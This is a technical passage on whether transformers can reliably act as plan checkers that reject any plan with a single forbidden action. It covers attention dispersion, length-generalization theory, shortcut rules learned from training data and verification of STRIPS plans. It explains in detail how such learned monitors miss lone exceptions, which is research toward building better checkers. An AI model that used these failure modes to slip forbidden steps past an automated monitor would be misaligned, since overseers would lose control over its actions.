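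Veličković and colleagues tested this effect by training a network with one attention head to pick out the highest-priority item in a set. Each item had a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten labels, and the network had to name the label of the item with the highest priority. After training on sets of 5 to 16 items, it was right 98.6% of the time on sets of 16, 81.3% on sets of 256, 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384, where guessing would give 10%. The head focused sharply on the right item in small sets and spread its attention more evenly as the sets grew.

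This experiment probably exaggerates how much a longer list weakens a lone exception. With random priorities, the highest of n priorities exceeds the second highest by 1/(n + 1) on average, which falls from about 0.06 at 16 items to 0.00006 at 16,384, so the task would get harder even for a head whose attention never dispersed. Lengthening a plan does not by itself make a forbidden action resemble a permitted one.

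### How much weight an exception keeps

If an exception scores δ above n − 1 other items that all tie, its attention weight is

e^δ / (e^δ + n − 1).

Veličković and colleagues measured the spread of attention scores in Gemma 2B as it processed a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The spread averaged 5.69 across all heads. The table shows the share of attention an exception would get if its score led the others by that much. It also shows the lead an exception would need to get half of the attention, which is the natural logarithm of n − 1 for a list of n items.

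| Items in the list | Weight of the exception with a lead of 5.69 | Lead needed for a weight of one half |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.50 | 5.7 |
| 3,000 | 0.09 | 8.0 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 | 10.3 |
| 300,000 | 0.001 | 12.6 |

Each tenfold increase in length raises the required lead by another 2.3 points. *Let's (not) just put things in Context* (2025) proves more generally that, in the worst case, the required lead grows with the logarithm of the context length.

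These weights are optimistic because the calculation gives the exception the highest score in the spread and every other action the lowest. In a real plan, some permitted actions resemble forbidden ones. If 30 of the 3,000 actions are near misses, such as deleting a temporary file, and score only 1 point below the exception, the exception's weight falls from 0.09 to 0.045.

Measurements on a two-step lookup task suggest that close competition is common. *ZenMargin* (2026) tested two models with about 3 billion parameters on inputs of 8,000 to 31,000 tokens, and examined the heads that put more than 20% of their attention on the relevant passage. In at least three quarters of these heads, the passage led the competing text by less than 1 point or trailed it.

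The average is also pessimistic because spreads vary enormously between heads. The largest spread in Gemma 2B was 14.78, enough to give an exception half of the attention among 2.6 million tied items. In Gemma 7B the largest was 32.74. A single head with a large spread is enough if it responds to exceptions, but the spread may be due to something irrelevant to the task. These figures therefore don't show how well either model would find a forbidden step.

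### An older bound and the reply to it

In *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, Hahn (2019) proved that replacing any one symbol except the last in an input of length n changes a softmax transformer's final vector by at most a constant divided by n, so that symbol can have only a small effect when n is large.

The proof tracks the change through the layers. The change can remain large at the position of the exchanged symbol, but every other position receives it only through attention, with a weight of order 1/n, and later steps can magnify it only by a fixed factor. With a fixed number of layers, the change at the last position is therefore still of order 1/n. The argument assumes that the depth is fixed, that the scores have a bound that doesn't depend on n, and that every step is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it can magnify a difference by at most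 a fixed factor.

The bound implies a limit on the network's confidence. If a clean plan and a plan with one exception produce nearly the same vector, the network gives them nearly the same probability of being safe. To be right about both, it must give the clean plan a probability just above one half and the other plan a probability just below. Hahn did not claim that transformers get such cases wrong, and noted that proving comparable limits on accuracy would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. Hahn lists the strings that contain only 1s, which is the plain "no exception" condition, among the languages that hard attention can recognise perfectly.

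The constant in the bound can also be enormous, because it contains the exponential of the largest possible score, raised to a power that grows with the number of layers. For a deep network at practical input lengths, the bound may not exclude anything.

In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) replied with hand-built transformers that solve two problems at every input length. In both problems, one symbol can change the answer. The first is parity, and the second, called FIRST, is to decide whether a string of bits begins with a 1. The transformers satisfy all of Hahn's premises. The probabilities they output approach one half, as Hahn's bound requires, but are always on the correct side of one half.

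To make the answers confident as well, Chiang and Cholak removed the Lipschitz premise by using layer normalization. This operation, which most transformers include, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. It turns the vector (s, −s) into (1, −1) for any positive s, so it can magnify a difference without limit. But in practice, software adds a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With the constant of 0.00001 that they used in their training experiments and s = 1/n, the first entry is 0.95 at n = 100, 0.30 at 1,000 and 0.03 at 10,000. Any such constant makes the operation Lipschitz continuous again, which restores Hahn's bound.

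Their other change removed the bound on the scores by multiplying every score by log n before applying softmax. A lead of 1 then becomes a lead of log n, and the favoured item's weight becomes n/(2n − 1), which is slightly above one half at every length. With this change, the transformer can solve FIRST with as much confidence as desired.

The scaling also helped in training. Ordinary transformers trained on FIRST with strings of length 10 did little better than guessing on strings of length 1,000, even though the task only requires looking at the first symbol. Transformers with scores multiplied by log n were perfect at length 1,000, whether they were trained on strings of length 10, 30, 100 or 300.

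### When a small weight becomes a wrong answer

A small attention weight causes an error only if something else cancels or swamps what it contributes. In the hand-built solution to FIRST, the weight on the first symbol goes to zero as the string grows, but the answer is always right because every other position contributes exactly zero. The best of the small networks that Li and Cotterell trained also found a single *a* among up to 499 other symbols without error.

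At extreme lengths, rounding can remove the exception's effect entirely. Veličković and colleagues consider a network that must report the highest-ranking item in a list, where all the items are identical except for one that may be added. Once the added item's weight falls below the precision of the arithmetic, the network computes the same result with and without it, so it must get one of the two lists wrong. With a spread of 5.69, their condition guarantees an error for lists longer than about 38,000 items in bfloat16 and about 2.5 billion in 32-bit arithmetic. The proof assumes that the result doesn't fall exactly on the boundary between two answers. The marker construction in the previous section avoids the problem because its results approach the boundary, 0, from opposite sides.

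Long before that, the combined contribution of the other items may outweigh the exception's. Chiang and Cholak illustrate this with a flawed transformer for FIRST, in which every symbol contributes at least a little to the output. If the first symbol's attention score exceeds the others' by more than log(n − 1), the answer is always right. With a smaller lead, a string that begins with 0 but contains many 1s can be misclassified. They suggest that ordinary training produces something similar, with a lead just big enough for the training lengths, because a trained network is unlikely to make any symbol's contribution exactly zero.

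How long the list can get before the other items obscure the exception depends on what each item contributes. Suppose the exception contributes 1 before weighting and each ordinary item contributes random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With a score lead of 5.69 among 30,000 items, the exception adds about 0.01 to the head's output. The noise partly averages out, to about 0.0006, so a weight of 1% is easily enough. At 3 million items, the signal is only 1.7 times as large as the noise, and errors become frequent. This case is favourable because the noise is independent across items. If hundreds of permitted actions all look slightly forbidden in the same way, their contributions add up instead of cancelling.

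Low-precision attention adds noise to the scores. In *ZenMargin*'s measurements, a plain 4-bit format added errors of 1.04 to 1.23 points, more than most of the leads it had to preserve. Even so, the relevant passage lost only 10% to 15% of its attention at 31,000 tokens, and a more careful 4-bit format cut the errors to about 0.1 points. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that when keys and values were stored in 8 bits, between 60 and 120 positions shared each distinct score, and more did so in longer contexts, but a score well clear of the others remained distinct. Rounding is therefore more likely to hide an exception that resembles its neighbours than one that stands out.

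The two failures also produce different errors. As an exception's weight shrinks, the head's output approaches its output for a clean list. A checker that correctly approves clean lists will then approve this one too and miss the exception. Accumulated contributions from ordinary items can push the output in either direction, so they can cause false alarms as well as missed exceptions.

### Repairs and what they cost

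The simplest way to sharpen attention is to divide all the scores by a temperature below 1. At a temperature of zero this becomes hard attention, which never disperses. But if a wrong item has the top score, sharpening gives it even more of the weight. Veličković and colleagues therefore propose an adaptive temperature, which depends on how spread out a head's attention already is.

The method raised the trained maximum-finding network's accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384, without further training. Veličković and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma 2B with it on thirty algorithmic tasks. It improved results on nearly all of them but worsened results on a few, including heapsort. The method requires a second softmax computation. Veličković and colleagues call it ad hoc and say that their theorem still applies to it.

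Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, returned to scaling by log n but let each head learn its own multiplier s. As the list grows, an item whose score leads all others by more than 1/s attracts nearly all of the attention, but attention spreads out if all the scores lie within 1/s of each other. The change added 144 parameters to a model with 162 million. Trained on sequences of 1,024 tokens, the model could retrieve a hidden fact reasonably accurately at about ten times that length. Swapping the new function into an already trained model worked less well and hurt performance on short contexts, so the full benefit requires training with it from the start.

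Sparse attention makes a larger change by replacing softmax with a function that can give items exactly zero weight. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) uses entmax, a family of functions that compute a threshold from the scores and give zero weight to every item below it. With sparsemax, one member of the family, an exception that scores 1 higher than the other items, which all tie, gets a weight of exactly 1, whether there are ten other items or ten million. The paper also introduces ASEntmax, a version that learns how to rescale the scores as the input gets longer.

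They compared these functions on a task of recalling values stored under given keys, and on "needle" tests, which ask for a fact hidden in a long text:

| Attention function | Recall at 65,536 tokens, trained on 64 | Simple needle test at 16,000 tokens, trained on 2,000 | Harder needle test at 8,000 tokens, trained on 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 3.0% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| Scalable-Softmax | 26.7% | 75.2% | 14.8% |
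| Entmax | 9.3% | 1.2% | 7.2% |
| ASEntmax | 95.3% | 97.4% | 25.4% |

Length-aware sparse attention performs best by a wide margin, but it still fails three quarters of the harder needle tests at only four times the training length. None of the functions learned to sort lists eight times longer than those in training.

Sparse functions also need their own fast implementations. *TabICLv2* (2026), which describes a model for tables of data, keeps softmax and rescales the scores instead, partly because the alternatives don't work with FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation. For universal conditions, the exact zeros are a more serious drawback. If a head scores an exception too low, softmax still lets it contribute a little, and a later layer might pick it up, but under entmax it may contribute nothing to that head's output. Shortlisting documents has the same problem. *Can Language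 Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failed retrieval at around a million tokens to dispersion and tests shortlisting the most relevant documents first, which would miss the only exception if its document weren't shortlisted.

No single scaling factor suits every head. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, show that the right factor depends on how many competitors have scores close to the top one. This explains why earlier analyses arrived at different factors, from the square root of log n to the square of log n. Too little scaling leaves the top competitors mixed together, and too much makes attention collapse onto very few items. *AdaRoPE* (2026) also argues that heads need different factors. In a plan checker, a head that looks for one forbidden step should focus its attention sharply, but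 a head that compares the number of payments with the number of approvals has to spread its attention evenly.

Dispersion is only part of the problem, because the head must also concentrate on the right item. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), scaling by the logarithm of length substantially reduced the loss of retrieval accuracy that ordinary attention suffers beyond its training length. But one sparse design retrieved poorly even though its attention stayed about equally concentrated as inputs grew.

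Moreover, needle tests always contain something to find. A network that confirms a universal condition must also answer correctly when there is no exception, and a sharpened head will then concentrate on whichever permitted action most resembles one. This is harmless if the value at that position clearly marks the action as permitted, as in the hard-attention construction. If the value is ambiguous, sharpening can cause a false alarm by amplifying a weak signal that was previously diluted among thousands of ordinary items.

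## Learning a universal rule that holds on longer inputs

Many rules give the same answers on short lists. A network trained on lists of 50 items might have learned to accept only lists with no forbidden items, or to accept any list with few of them. Its answer on a list of 5,000 items depends on which rule it learned, and the training data may not determine which one that is.

### C-RASP and the program for "no exception"

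Theorists use C-RASP, the small language of counting and comparing, to predict which rules carry over to longer inputs. Andy Yang and David Chiang introduced it in 2024, and Huang, Yang and colleagues (2025) added information about positions in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. A C-RASP program is a sequence of lines, each of which computes a truth value or a whole number at every position i of the input and may use the results of earlier lines.

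| Operation | Result at position i |
|---|---|
| Symbol test | whether item i is a given symbol |
| Logic | "not" or "and", applied to earlier truth values |
| Count | the number of positions up to and including i where an earlier line is true |
| Arithmetic | the constant 1, or the sum or difference of two earlier numbers |
| Choice | one of two earlier numbers, depending on an earlier truth value |
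| Comparison | whether one number is at most another |

The program accepts the input if its last line is true at the last position. In the extended version, a line can also test, for example, whether i is even, and a count can be restricted to positions at a fixed small distance from i, such as the one just before it.

Three lines are enough for "no exception so far":

1. X(i) is true if item i is forbidden.
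2. C(i) is the number of positions up to i where X is true.
3. N(i) is true if C(i) = 0.

(The third line stands for C(i) ≤ 0, with 0 computed as 1 − 1.) If the third of a plan's four actions is forbidden, C is 0, 0, 1, 1 and N is true, true, false, false, so the program rejects the plan. The program works on plans of any length and needs no information about positions.

### Parity and the last relevant event

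No C-RASP program computes parity. Huang and colleagues first consider strings of n identical symbols and programs without positional information. Once n is large enough, each comparison between counts becomes a linear inequality in n, which stops switching between true and false as n grows further. Every program therefore gives the same answer on all long enough strings, whether n is even or odd.

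Positional information solves that special case, because the program can test whether the last position is even. It doesn't help if the 1s are far apart among 0s. If the spacing is a multiple of every period in the program and longer than any local distance it uses, the positional tests give the same result at every 1.

Flip-flop, the problem of recalling the last relevant event, also has no program. Suppose a log contains "lock", "unlock" and many irrelevant events, and we want to know whether the database is locked now. Counting each kind of event isn't enough, since "lock, unlock" and "unlock, lock" have the same totals. Huang and colleagues use a 2008 result in logic by Andreas Krebs to prove that more complex combinations of counts aren't enough either, if any number of irrelevant events may follow the last relevant one.

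"No violation so far" has the three-line program above, but "no violation since the last audit" has none. The second condition is true exactly when the most recent violation or audit was an audit, or when the log contains neither. Adding a check that the log contains an audit would turn a program for this condition into a program for flip-flop. Some transformers can express flip-flop, so the obstacle is in learning it.

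### An idealised learner that must generalise

Huang and colleagues prove that an idealised learner eventually generalises to longer inputs on every task that has a C-RASP program. The argument runs as follows:

1. For each n, the learner sees the correct outputs for every input of length up to n/2.
2. It considers transformers that accept inputs of up to n symbols and reproduce all those outputs. It picks one whose complexity penalty is within 1/n of the lowest possible.
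3. The penalty adds up the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. A further term discourages attention that depends on position alone, summed over all distances, because a network could otherwise acquire accidental links between positions too far apart to occur together in training.
4. If the task has a C-RASP program, one algorithm solves it at every length for a fixed penalty. The penalty of the learner's choice therefore stays bounded as n grows.
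5. Only finitely many algorithms have a penalty below a given bound. The learner may pick a different transformer at each n, but all its choices implement algorithms from this finite set.
6. Each wrong algorithm in the set makes a mistake at some finite length. Once n/2 has passed all these lengths, only correct algorithms remain, and the learner's choice is right on every input of length up to n.

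The theorem also covers any task that a certain idealised transformer can solve at all lengths while using positions only in periodic and local ways. Writing a C-RASP program for a task is a convenient way to show that it qualifies, but nobody knows whether every qualifying task has such a program. The lack of one is therefore strong evidence against length generalization, but not proof.

Another result in the paper excludes an important universal condition, that every step taken matches the corresponding step in an approved plan. Suppose the input contains a plan of N steps followed by a record of the N steps taken. For any qualifying task, a summary of the first half with a number of bits proportional to log N is enough to compute everything the network does in the second half. Checking the record exactly against an arbitrary plan requires a summary of at least N bits, so this task doesn't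 qualify.

Real training meets few of the theorem's premises. Even if each item can only be permitted or forbidden, there are more than 2 × 10¹⁵ lists of up to 50 items, and no training set contains them all. Gradient descent, the usual training method, doesn't minimise the penalty, although Huang and colleagues argue that standard initialisation tends to keep the positional term small. The transformers in the theorem multiply attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, and their computations must not depend on where in the context the task begins. They use learned absolute positional encodings or none, whereas many current language models use rotary encodings. The theorem also doesn't give the length at which generalization begins.

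### How well C-RASP predicts experiments

Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages, using inputs of up to 50 symbols. They then tested the models on lengths of 51 to 100 and 101 to 150. For the formal languages, the model had to predict at every position which symbols could legally come next, and a string counted as correct only if every prediction was right.

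They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. Transformers generalized to longer inputs on the 13 but not on the four, which include flip-flop. The algorithmic tasks followed the same pattern. Transformers generalized on majority, sorting and copying without repeated symbols, but not on parity, addition or copying with repeated symbols. Circuit classes predicted the results much less well, since transformers failed on addition, which is in AC0, and succeeded on majority, which is not.

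The runs they averaged had all reached 100% accuracy at the training lengths, except for those with the largest networks, which often stalled at about 99%. They also chose network sizes and learning rates partly by accuracy at lengths 51 to 100. The experiments therefore show what training can achieve under good conditions. The average run may do worse, as it did in Li and Cotterell's search for a single *a*.

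One of the 13 languages contains exactly the strings of 1s, which is the "no exception" condition. A network with one layer, one head and vectors of length 16 was enough for it. But the test is easy, because the only legal options after a string of 1s are always another 1 or the end, and a network can predict that without being able to detect a 0.

### Average sensitivity

Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, use average sensitivity to explain why transformers struggle to learn parity even though suitable weights exist. Average sensitivity is the number of single-bit changes to an n-bit string that would alter the answer, averaged over all 2ⁿ strings. Changing any bit alters parity, so its average sensitivity is n, the highest possible. For majority it is roughly √n, because a single change matters only when the numbers of 0s and 1s are nearly equal.

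The condition "every bit is 1", or AND, is at the other extreme. On the string of all 1s, changing any of the n bits alters the answer. On each of the n strings with exactly one 0, only changing that 0 does. On every other string, no single change alters the answer. The total across all strings is 2n such changes, and dividing by the 2ⁿ strings gives an average of n·2^(1−n).

| Number of bits | Parity | AND |
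|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.00004 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.00000000000009 |

To compute a highly sensitive function on long inputs, a transformer needs large weights or strong magnification from layer normalization. Hahn and Rofin prove that tiny random changes to the weights usually destroy this effect. With outputs of +1 and −1, the average squared change in the output is at least about the average sensitivity divided by the input length n, for long inputs and wide networks. For parity this bound is 1, the same change as if every output moved from +1 or −1 to 0, which favors neither answer. For AND the bound is practically zero, so it doesn't show that AND is fragile in this way.

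Weights that solve parity are therefore isolated points that gradient descent is unlikely to reach. If training ends slightly off such a point, the network may still be right at the training length but will fail on long enough inputs. Hahn and Rofin trained networks on inputs of length 4 to 30 and measured how much small weight changes altered the output. For parity, the effect grew steadily with length. For majority and two other less sensitive functions, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. When the network wrote out the running parity step by step, the effect stayed small even at a length of about 300.

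The theorem applies to transformers without future masking, in the limit of very long inputs. It describes the solutions that exist but not how training reaches them.

Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, use the same measure, average sensitivity, to prove that one layer cannot compute parity. In a single layer, each number a head outputs is a ratio of two weighted sums of the input bits. The answer therefore depends on a fixed collection of polynomial inequalities of bounded degree, and a known theorem limits the average sensitivity of such a function to about √n, which is too low for parity. Two layers are the minimum, but the known two-layer constructions need unusual features such as hard attention. The paper also describes a four-layer transformer that solves parity with softmax, no layer normalization and positional encodings that don't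 depend on the input length.

### Why easy rules can still go unlearned

AND's low average sensitivity helps learning, since a solution needn't be fragile, but it also means that random data almost never test the rule. Changing a single bit can change the answer for only 51 of the possible 50-bit strings, or about one in 20 trillion. A million random strings would almost certainly include none of these, so a network that always reported an exception would be right every time.

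A preference for insensitive functions doesn't fix this, because "always report an exception" has an average sensitivity of zero, which is lower than AND's. Hahn and Rofin observed this preference when they trained networks on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible 10-bit strings, labelled by random functions, and had them label the rest. The resulting functions were less sensitive than the originals, and the fewer strings the network had seen, the less sensitive they were.

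More balanced training data can lead to a different shortcut. Suppose a developer trains a plan checker on 1,000 plans of 20 actions each. Half are clean, and the other half come from careless agents and contain between 6 and 14 forbidden actions. All three of these rules fit the training data perfectly:

| Reject the plan if | 20 actions, 1 forbidden | 400 actions, 1 forbidden | 400 actions, 20 forbidden |
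|---|---|---|---|
| any action is forbidden | reject | reject | reject |
| more than 3 actions are forbidden | approve | approve | reject |
| more than 10% of actions are forbidden | approve | approve | approve |

The last two rules approve plans that are mostly fine, when they should approve only plans that are entirely fine. Every approval in the table is a missed exception. A held-out test set from the same source would not reveal this problem, because its unsafe plans would also contain at least six forbidden actions.

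A transformer can easily learn the percentage rule because an equal-attention head already computes the fraction of forbidden actions. In these data the fraction is either 0 or at least 0.3. A threshold of 0.15 separates the two groups with a wide margin, and no training example requires a lower one.

Adding near misses, which are plans with exactly one forbidden action, rules out both shortcuts at a length of 20, but not every rule based on percentages. Suppose a network trains on lists of all lengths up to 50, including many near misses, and learns to report an exception only when the fraction of exceptions is above 0.01. A lone exception makes that fraction at least 0.02 in any training list, so the network is right on all of them. It is also right on every list of up to 99 items, so a test at nearly twice the training length would find no errors. But it misses every lone exception in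 lists of 100 or more items.

No published experiment seems to isolate the effect of near misses on learning a "no exception" rule. Li and Cotterell used only near misses as positive examples in their single-*a* task, but they didn't compare this with training on strings that contained many *a*s.

The closest evidence comes from Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*. One of their tasks is to decide whether a string contains every symbol of an alphabet. This is a universal condition, and a missing symbol is an exception. With 15 symbols, only about 3 in a million random strings of length 15 contain them all, compared with about 60% at length 50. Short random strings therefore give the network almost no examples in which the condition is true.

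Henry and colleagues trained networks on different numbers and lengths of strings and tested them on strings five times as long. Longer training strings greatly reduced the number of examples needed, even with the total number of training symbols held fixed. Their theory predicts this for networks with fixed precision. No number of examples guarantees generalization if the training strings are below a certain length. Just above that length, the number needed can be exponentially large because few strings are informative. Somewhat longer strings reduce the number sharply, but lengthening them further helps little.

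Longer random strings help with that task because they meet the condition more often. They have the opposite effect for "no item is forbidden", since a longer random list is more likely to contain a forbidden item. A developer would have to set the number of forbidden items deliberately, and include lists with none and lists with exactly one at every length.

The theorem also bounds the error only on random strings. If each item is equally likely to be permitted or forbidden, about one list in a million begins with 20 permitted items. A network that fails only on lists that begin this way would satisfy a guarantee of 99% accuracy at every length but be useless for certifying long plans.

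### How long the training inputs must be

Chen, Ma and Li (2025), in *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization*, ask up to what length a learner must see every input in training to identify the correct rule. If two rules of limited complexity agree on all those inputs but differ on longer ones, no learner can know which is correct. The required length is therefore the shortest one by which every two different rules within the complexity limit have disagreed on at least one input. A learner that always picks the simplest rule consistent with the data needs inputs only up to this length.

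A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and remembers only which of c states it is in. If a learner knows that the correct automaton has at most c states, the automaton's answers on all strings of up to 2c − 2 symbols are enough to identify it. "No exception so far" needs two states, one for "none yet" and one for "found", so a learner that knows the maximum is two can identify the automaton from all strings of up to two symbols.

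Chen and colleagues also study rules with one layer of counting. For a list of n items with c exceptions, such a rule reports a problem if

a·c − b·n − d > 0,

where a, b and d are whole numbers between −T and T, and a is positive. "There is an exception" has a = 1 and b = d = 0. "More than a tenth of the items are exceptions" has a = 10, b = 1 and d = 0. These two rules agree on every list of up to nine items, because a single exception among nine is already more than a tenth. They first differ on a list of ten with exactly one exception.

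A learner that prefers small constants would choose the correct rule long before that. With T = 1, only a few rules are possible, and lists of up to two items are enough to identify "there is an exception" as the correct one. In general, lists whose length grows as T² are enough. But gradient descent has no known preference for small constants. The threshold of 0.01 in the earlier example corresponds to a = 100, which may be just as easy for a network to represent as a small constant.

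For deeper rules the results are much worse:

| Family of rules | Measure of size | Sufficient training length |
|---|---|---|
| Finite automata | number of states, c | 2c − 2 |
| One layer of counting | largest constant, T | grows as T² |
| Two layers of counting, with restrictions | T and the number of heads, K | T raised to a power that grows with K |
| C-RASP with two or more layers | size of the program | no computable bound |
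| C-RASP without subtraction, and fixed-precision transformers | size of the program or network | exponential in a power of the size |

Chen and colleagues proved the first three bounds. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) derives other bounds for idealised transformers with one or two layers, and these bounds depend on the size of the weights, among other things. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026), Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues proved the last two results in the table.

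"No computable bound" means that no algorithm can take a program size and return a training length sufficient for all programs of that size. To prove this, Yang and colleagues show how to turn any system of equations in whole numbers into a C-RASP program that accepts some string if and only if the system has a solution. One of their examples is x⁴ + y⁴ + z⁴ = w⁴, which has the solution x = 95,800, y = 217,519, z = 414,560 and w = 422,481. A string that encodes this solution has more than a million symbols. On strings too short to encode any solution, the program behaves like one that rejects everything.

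If a computable bound existed, an algorithm could decide whether any given system has a solution by running its program on all strings up to that bound. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this, so no computable bound exists. The same is true for transformers with two or more layers whose attention keeps enough precision to count. This is consistent with the theorem of Huang and colleagues, because a sufficient length can exist for every qualifying task even though no general method can compute it.

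The basic universal condition can be checked by counting exceptions and testing whether the count is 0. This doesn't require subtracting one count from another, so the exponential bound applies. Yang and colleagues prove that this bound is the best possible in the worst case, but it is far too large to be useful for a network with billions of parameters. Henry and colleagues give finer bounds for fixed-precision transformers, but these also depend on the number of distinct values in the number format. Henry and colleagues also prove that the length being bounded can grow at least in proportion to that number, which is about 65,000 for a 16-bit format.

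### What tests at short lengths can support

A network that is right on every list of up to 50 items could still have learned a rule that fails on longer lists. Trusting it at 5,000 items requires assuming that training favours the right rule among all those that fit the shorter lists. The experiments with C-RASP give some support for this, because "no exception" has one of the simplest possible programs and networks tend to generalise on tasks with such programs. But the experiments only tested inputs up to three times the training length.

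Testing on longer lists is a partial remedy, and it is easy to do badly. Suppose each item has a 1.4% chance of being forbidden. Then about half of 50-item lists are clean and about a third contain exactly one exception, which makes a good test. At 5,000 items, the same probability gives about 70 exceptions per list, and clean lists practically never occur. The network with a threshold of 0.01 would correctly reject nearly all of these lists, but the test would not distinguish it from a network that rejects every list.

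A better test uses pairs of lists at the lengths that matter in practice. One list in each pair contains only permitted items, and the other is identical except that a forbidden item replaces one of them. The tester varies where the forbidden item appears and how closely it resembles the permitted ones. A network that relies on percentages will approve both lists, and one that reports an exception in every long list will reject both, so neither can pass.

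## Checking every step of a plan

Whether an action is allowed often depends on what came before it. Suppose the database agent plans to make a new backup and then delete the old ones. That order is safe, but the reverse leaves the company without a backup for a while. A checker that gives each action a fixed "permitted" or "forbidden" flag, as in the earlier sections, cannot tell the two plans apart because they contain the same actions.

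Whether a step is valid depends on what is true just before it. A checker could compute this by going through the plan and updating a record of the world after every action. But a fixed number of layers can't process a long plan one action at a time, so a single pass needs a way to compute in parallel what is true before each step.

### Plan verification in STRIPS

Planning researchers usually describe such problems in STRIPS, a formalism from 1971. A state is a set of facts, and any fact outside the set is false. An action has preconditions, which must hold when the agent takes it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. All other facts stay the same. In the backup example, "delete old backups" has the precondition "a new backup exists", and "make a new backup" makes that fact true.

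A planning domain fixes the types of fact and the types of action. ("Domain" here does not mean the domain of a universal condition.) The types have slots for objects, so each choice of ball, room and gripper in "pick up ball b in room r with gripper g" gives a separate action. A planning instance adds a set of objects, an initial state and a goal.

A plan is valid if every action's preconditions hold when that action is taken and every goal fact holds at the end. This is a universal condition over the preconditions of each step and the goal facts, and a single false precondition or unmet goal is an exception.

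Sarrof, Du and colleagues (2026), in *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans*, asked when a transformer trained on short plans can learn to verify long ones in a single pass. They found that the answer depends mostly on how actions change facts, and they distinguish four classes of planning domain:

| Class | What effects can do | How to find out whether a fact is true now |
|---|---|---|
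| Delete-free | only make facts true | check whether it was true at the start or any action has made it true |
| Well-formed | make facts true or false, and always change them | take its starting value, add the times it became true and subtract the times it became false |
| General STRIPS | make facts true or false, even if they already were | find the last action that affected it |
| Conditional effects | depend on the state when the agent acts | may require a parity |

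Each class contains the ones above it, except that a delete-free domain need not be well-formed.

### Truth by counting

One of their planning domains, called Colors, involves bags and coloured balls. Each action adds a colour to a bag or removes one. In the well-formed version, the agent can add red to a bag only if the bag has no red, and can remove red only if the bag has some, so additions and removals of red must alternate. If the bag starts without red, the number of additions minus the number of removals is always 0 or 1, and the bag contains red exactly when this difference is 1.

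In the general STRIPS version, the agent may add red to a bag that already has it, which does nothing. Counting then fails:

| Actions on one bag, in order | Additions − removals | Red in the bag at the end? |
|---|---|---|
| add red, remove red, add red | 1 | yes |
| add red, add red, remove red | 1 | no |

The totals are the same, and only the last action gives the answer.

For the two classes where counting works, Sarrof and colleagues write a program in C-RASP, the language of counting and comparing from the previous section. The input is the initial state, the plan and the goal, with a separator between them. The program works as follows:

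1. It counts separators to tell which part of the input each position belongs to.
2. For each precondition of each step, it counts the earlier actions that made the fact true and those that made it false, and combines these counts with the fact's initial value.
3. It marks the step as invalid if the result differs from what the precondition requires.
4. It tests each goal fact in the same way, with counts over the whole plan.
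5. It accepts if the number of invalid steps is 0 and the number of unmet goals is 0.

The program tests all the plan's steps in parallel, without simulating the plan, so the number of sequential operations doesn't grow with the plan's length.

The counts can go wrong after an invalid step. If a plan removes red from a bag that has none, the difference becomes −1, and later results for that bag are meaningless. The program still detects the violation, because all the steps before the first invalid one were applicable. The counts are therefore right up to that point, so the program marks that step, and the number of invalid steps stays above 0 whatever happens afterwards.

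### The last relevant action, and parity

Plans in general STRIPS can be harder to verify because STRIPS contains flip-flop, the problem of recalling the last relevant event. The proof uses a planning instance with one fact and three actions, like a lamp that the agent can switch on, switch off or leave alone. No action has preconditions, the lamp starts off, and the goal is for it to be on. A plan is valid exactly when its last switching action turns the lamp on. No C-RASP program can check this, even with local and periodic information about positions, so none can verify plans in that domain.

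Conditional effects can be harder still. In the puzzle Lights Out, the goal is to turn all the lights off. Pressing a light toggles it and its neighbours, so the effect on each light depends on whether it was on or off. Whether a light ends up off depends on whether the number of presses that affected it was odd or even.

Three lights in a row are enough to show that the puzzle contains parity. All three lights are off at the start. Pressing the left light and then the middle one changes only the right light, because both presses switch the other two lights, which cancels out. Pressing the left light twice changes nothing. In a plan built from these two pairs of presses, all the lights are off at the end exactly when the first pair occurs an even number of times.

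These results cover particular planning domains and don't imply that every domain outside the two easy classes is hard. Satellite, for example, is outside both classes. It isn't well-formed because the agent can take the same picture twice, and each time the effect is that the picture exists. But no action makes that fact false, so a checker only needs to know whether at least one action made it true. The rules for delete-free and well-formed domains apply to each fact separately, so a program could use one rule for some facts and the other for the rest.

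Sarrof and colleagues examined the ten domains of a 2023 planning competition by hand and judged 70% of them to be well-formed. In some cases this depends on which initial states the competition's problem generator can produce. In Ferry, for instance, boarding a car puts it on the ferry, but the preconditions don't require that it isn't there already. It never is, because every car starts at a single location and no action can put it both at a location and on the ferry.

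Software may fit these classes less well than competition domains do, because many commands can run twice without harm. For example, granting access to a user who already has it does nothing, and one "revoke" then cancels both grants. A log of such commands is like the general version of Colors.

### Objects that never appeared in training

The C-RASP program has separate lines for each fact and each action with the objects filled in. That works for a fixed set of objects, but if the training plans only had 90 balls, the program has no line for ball 140.

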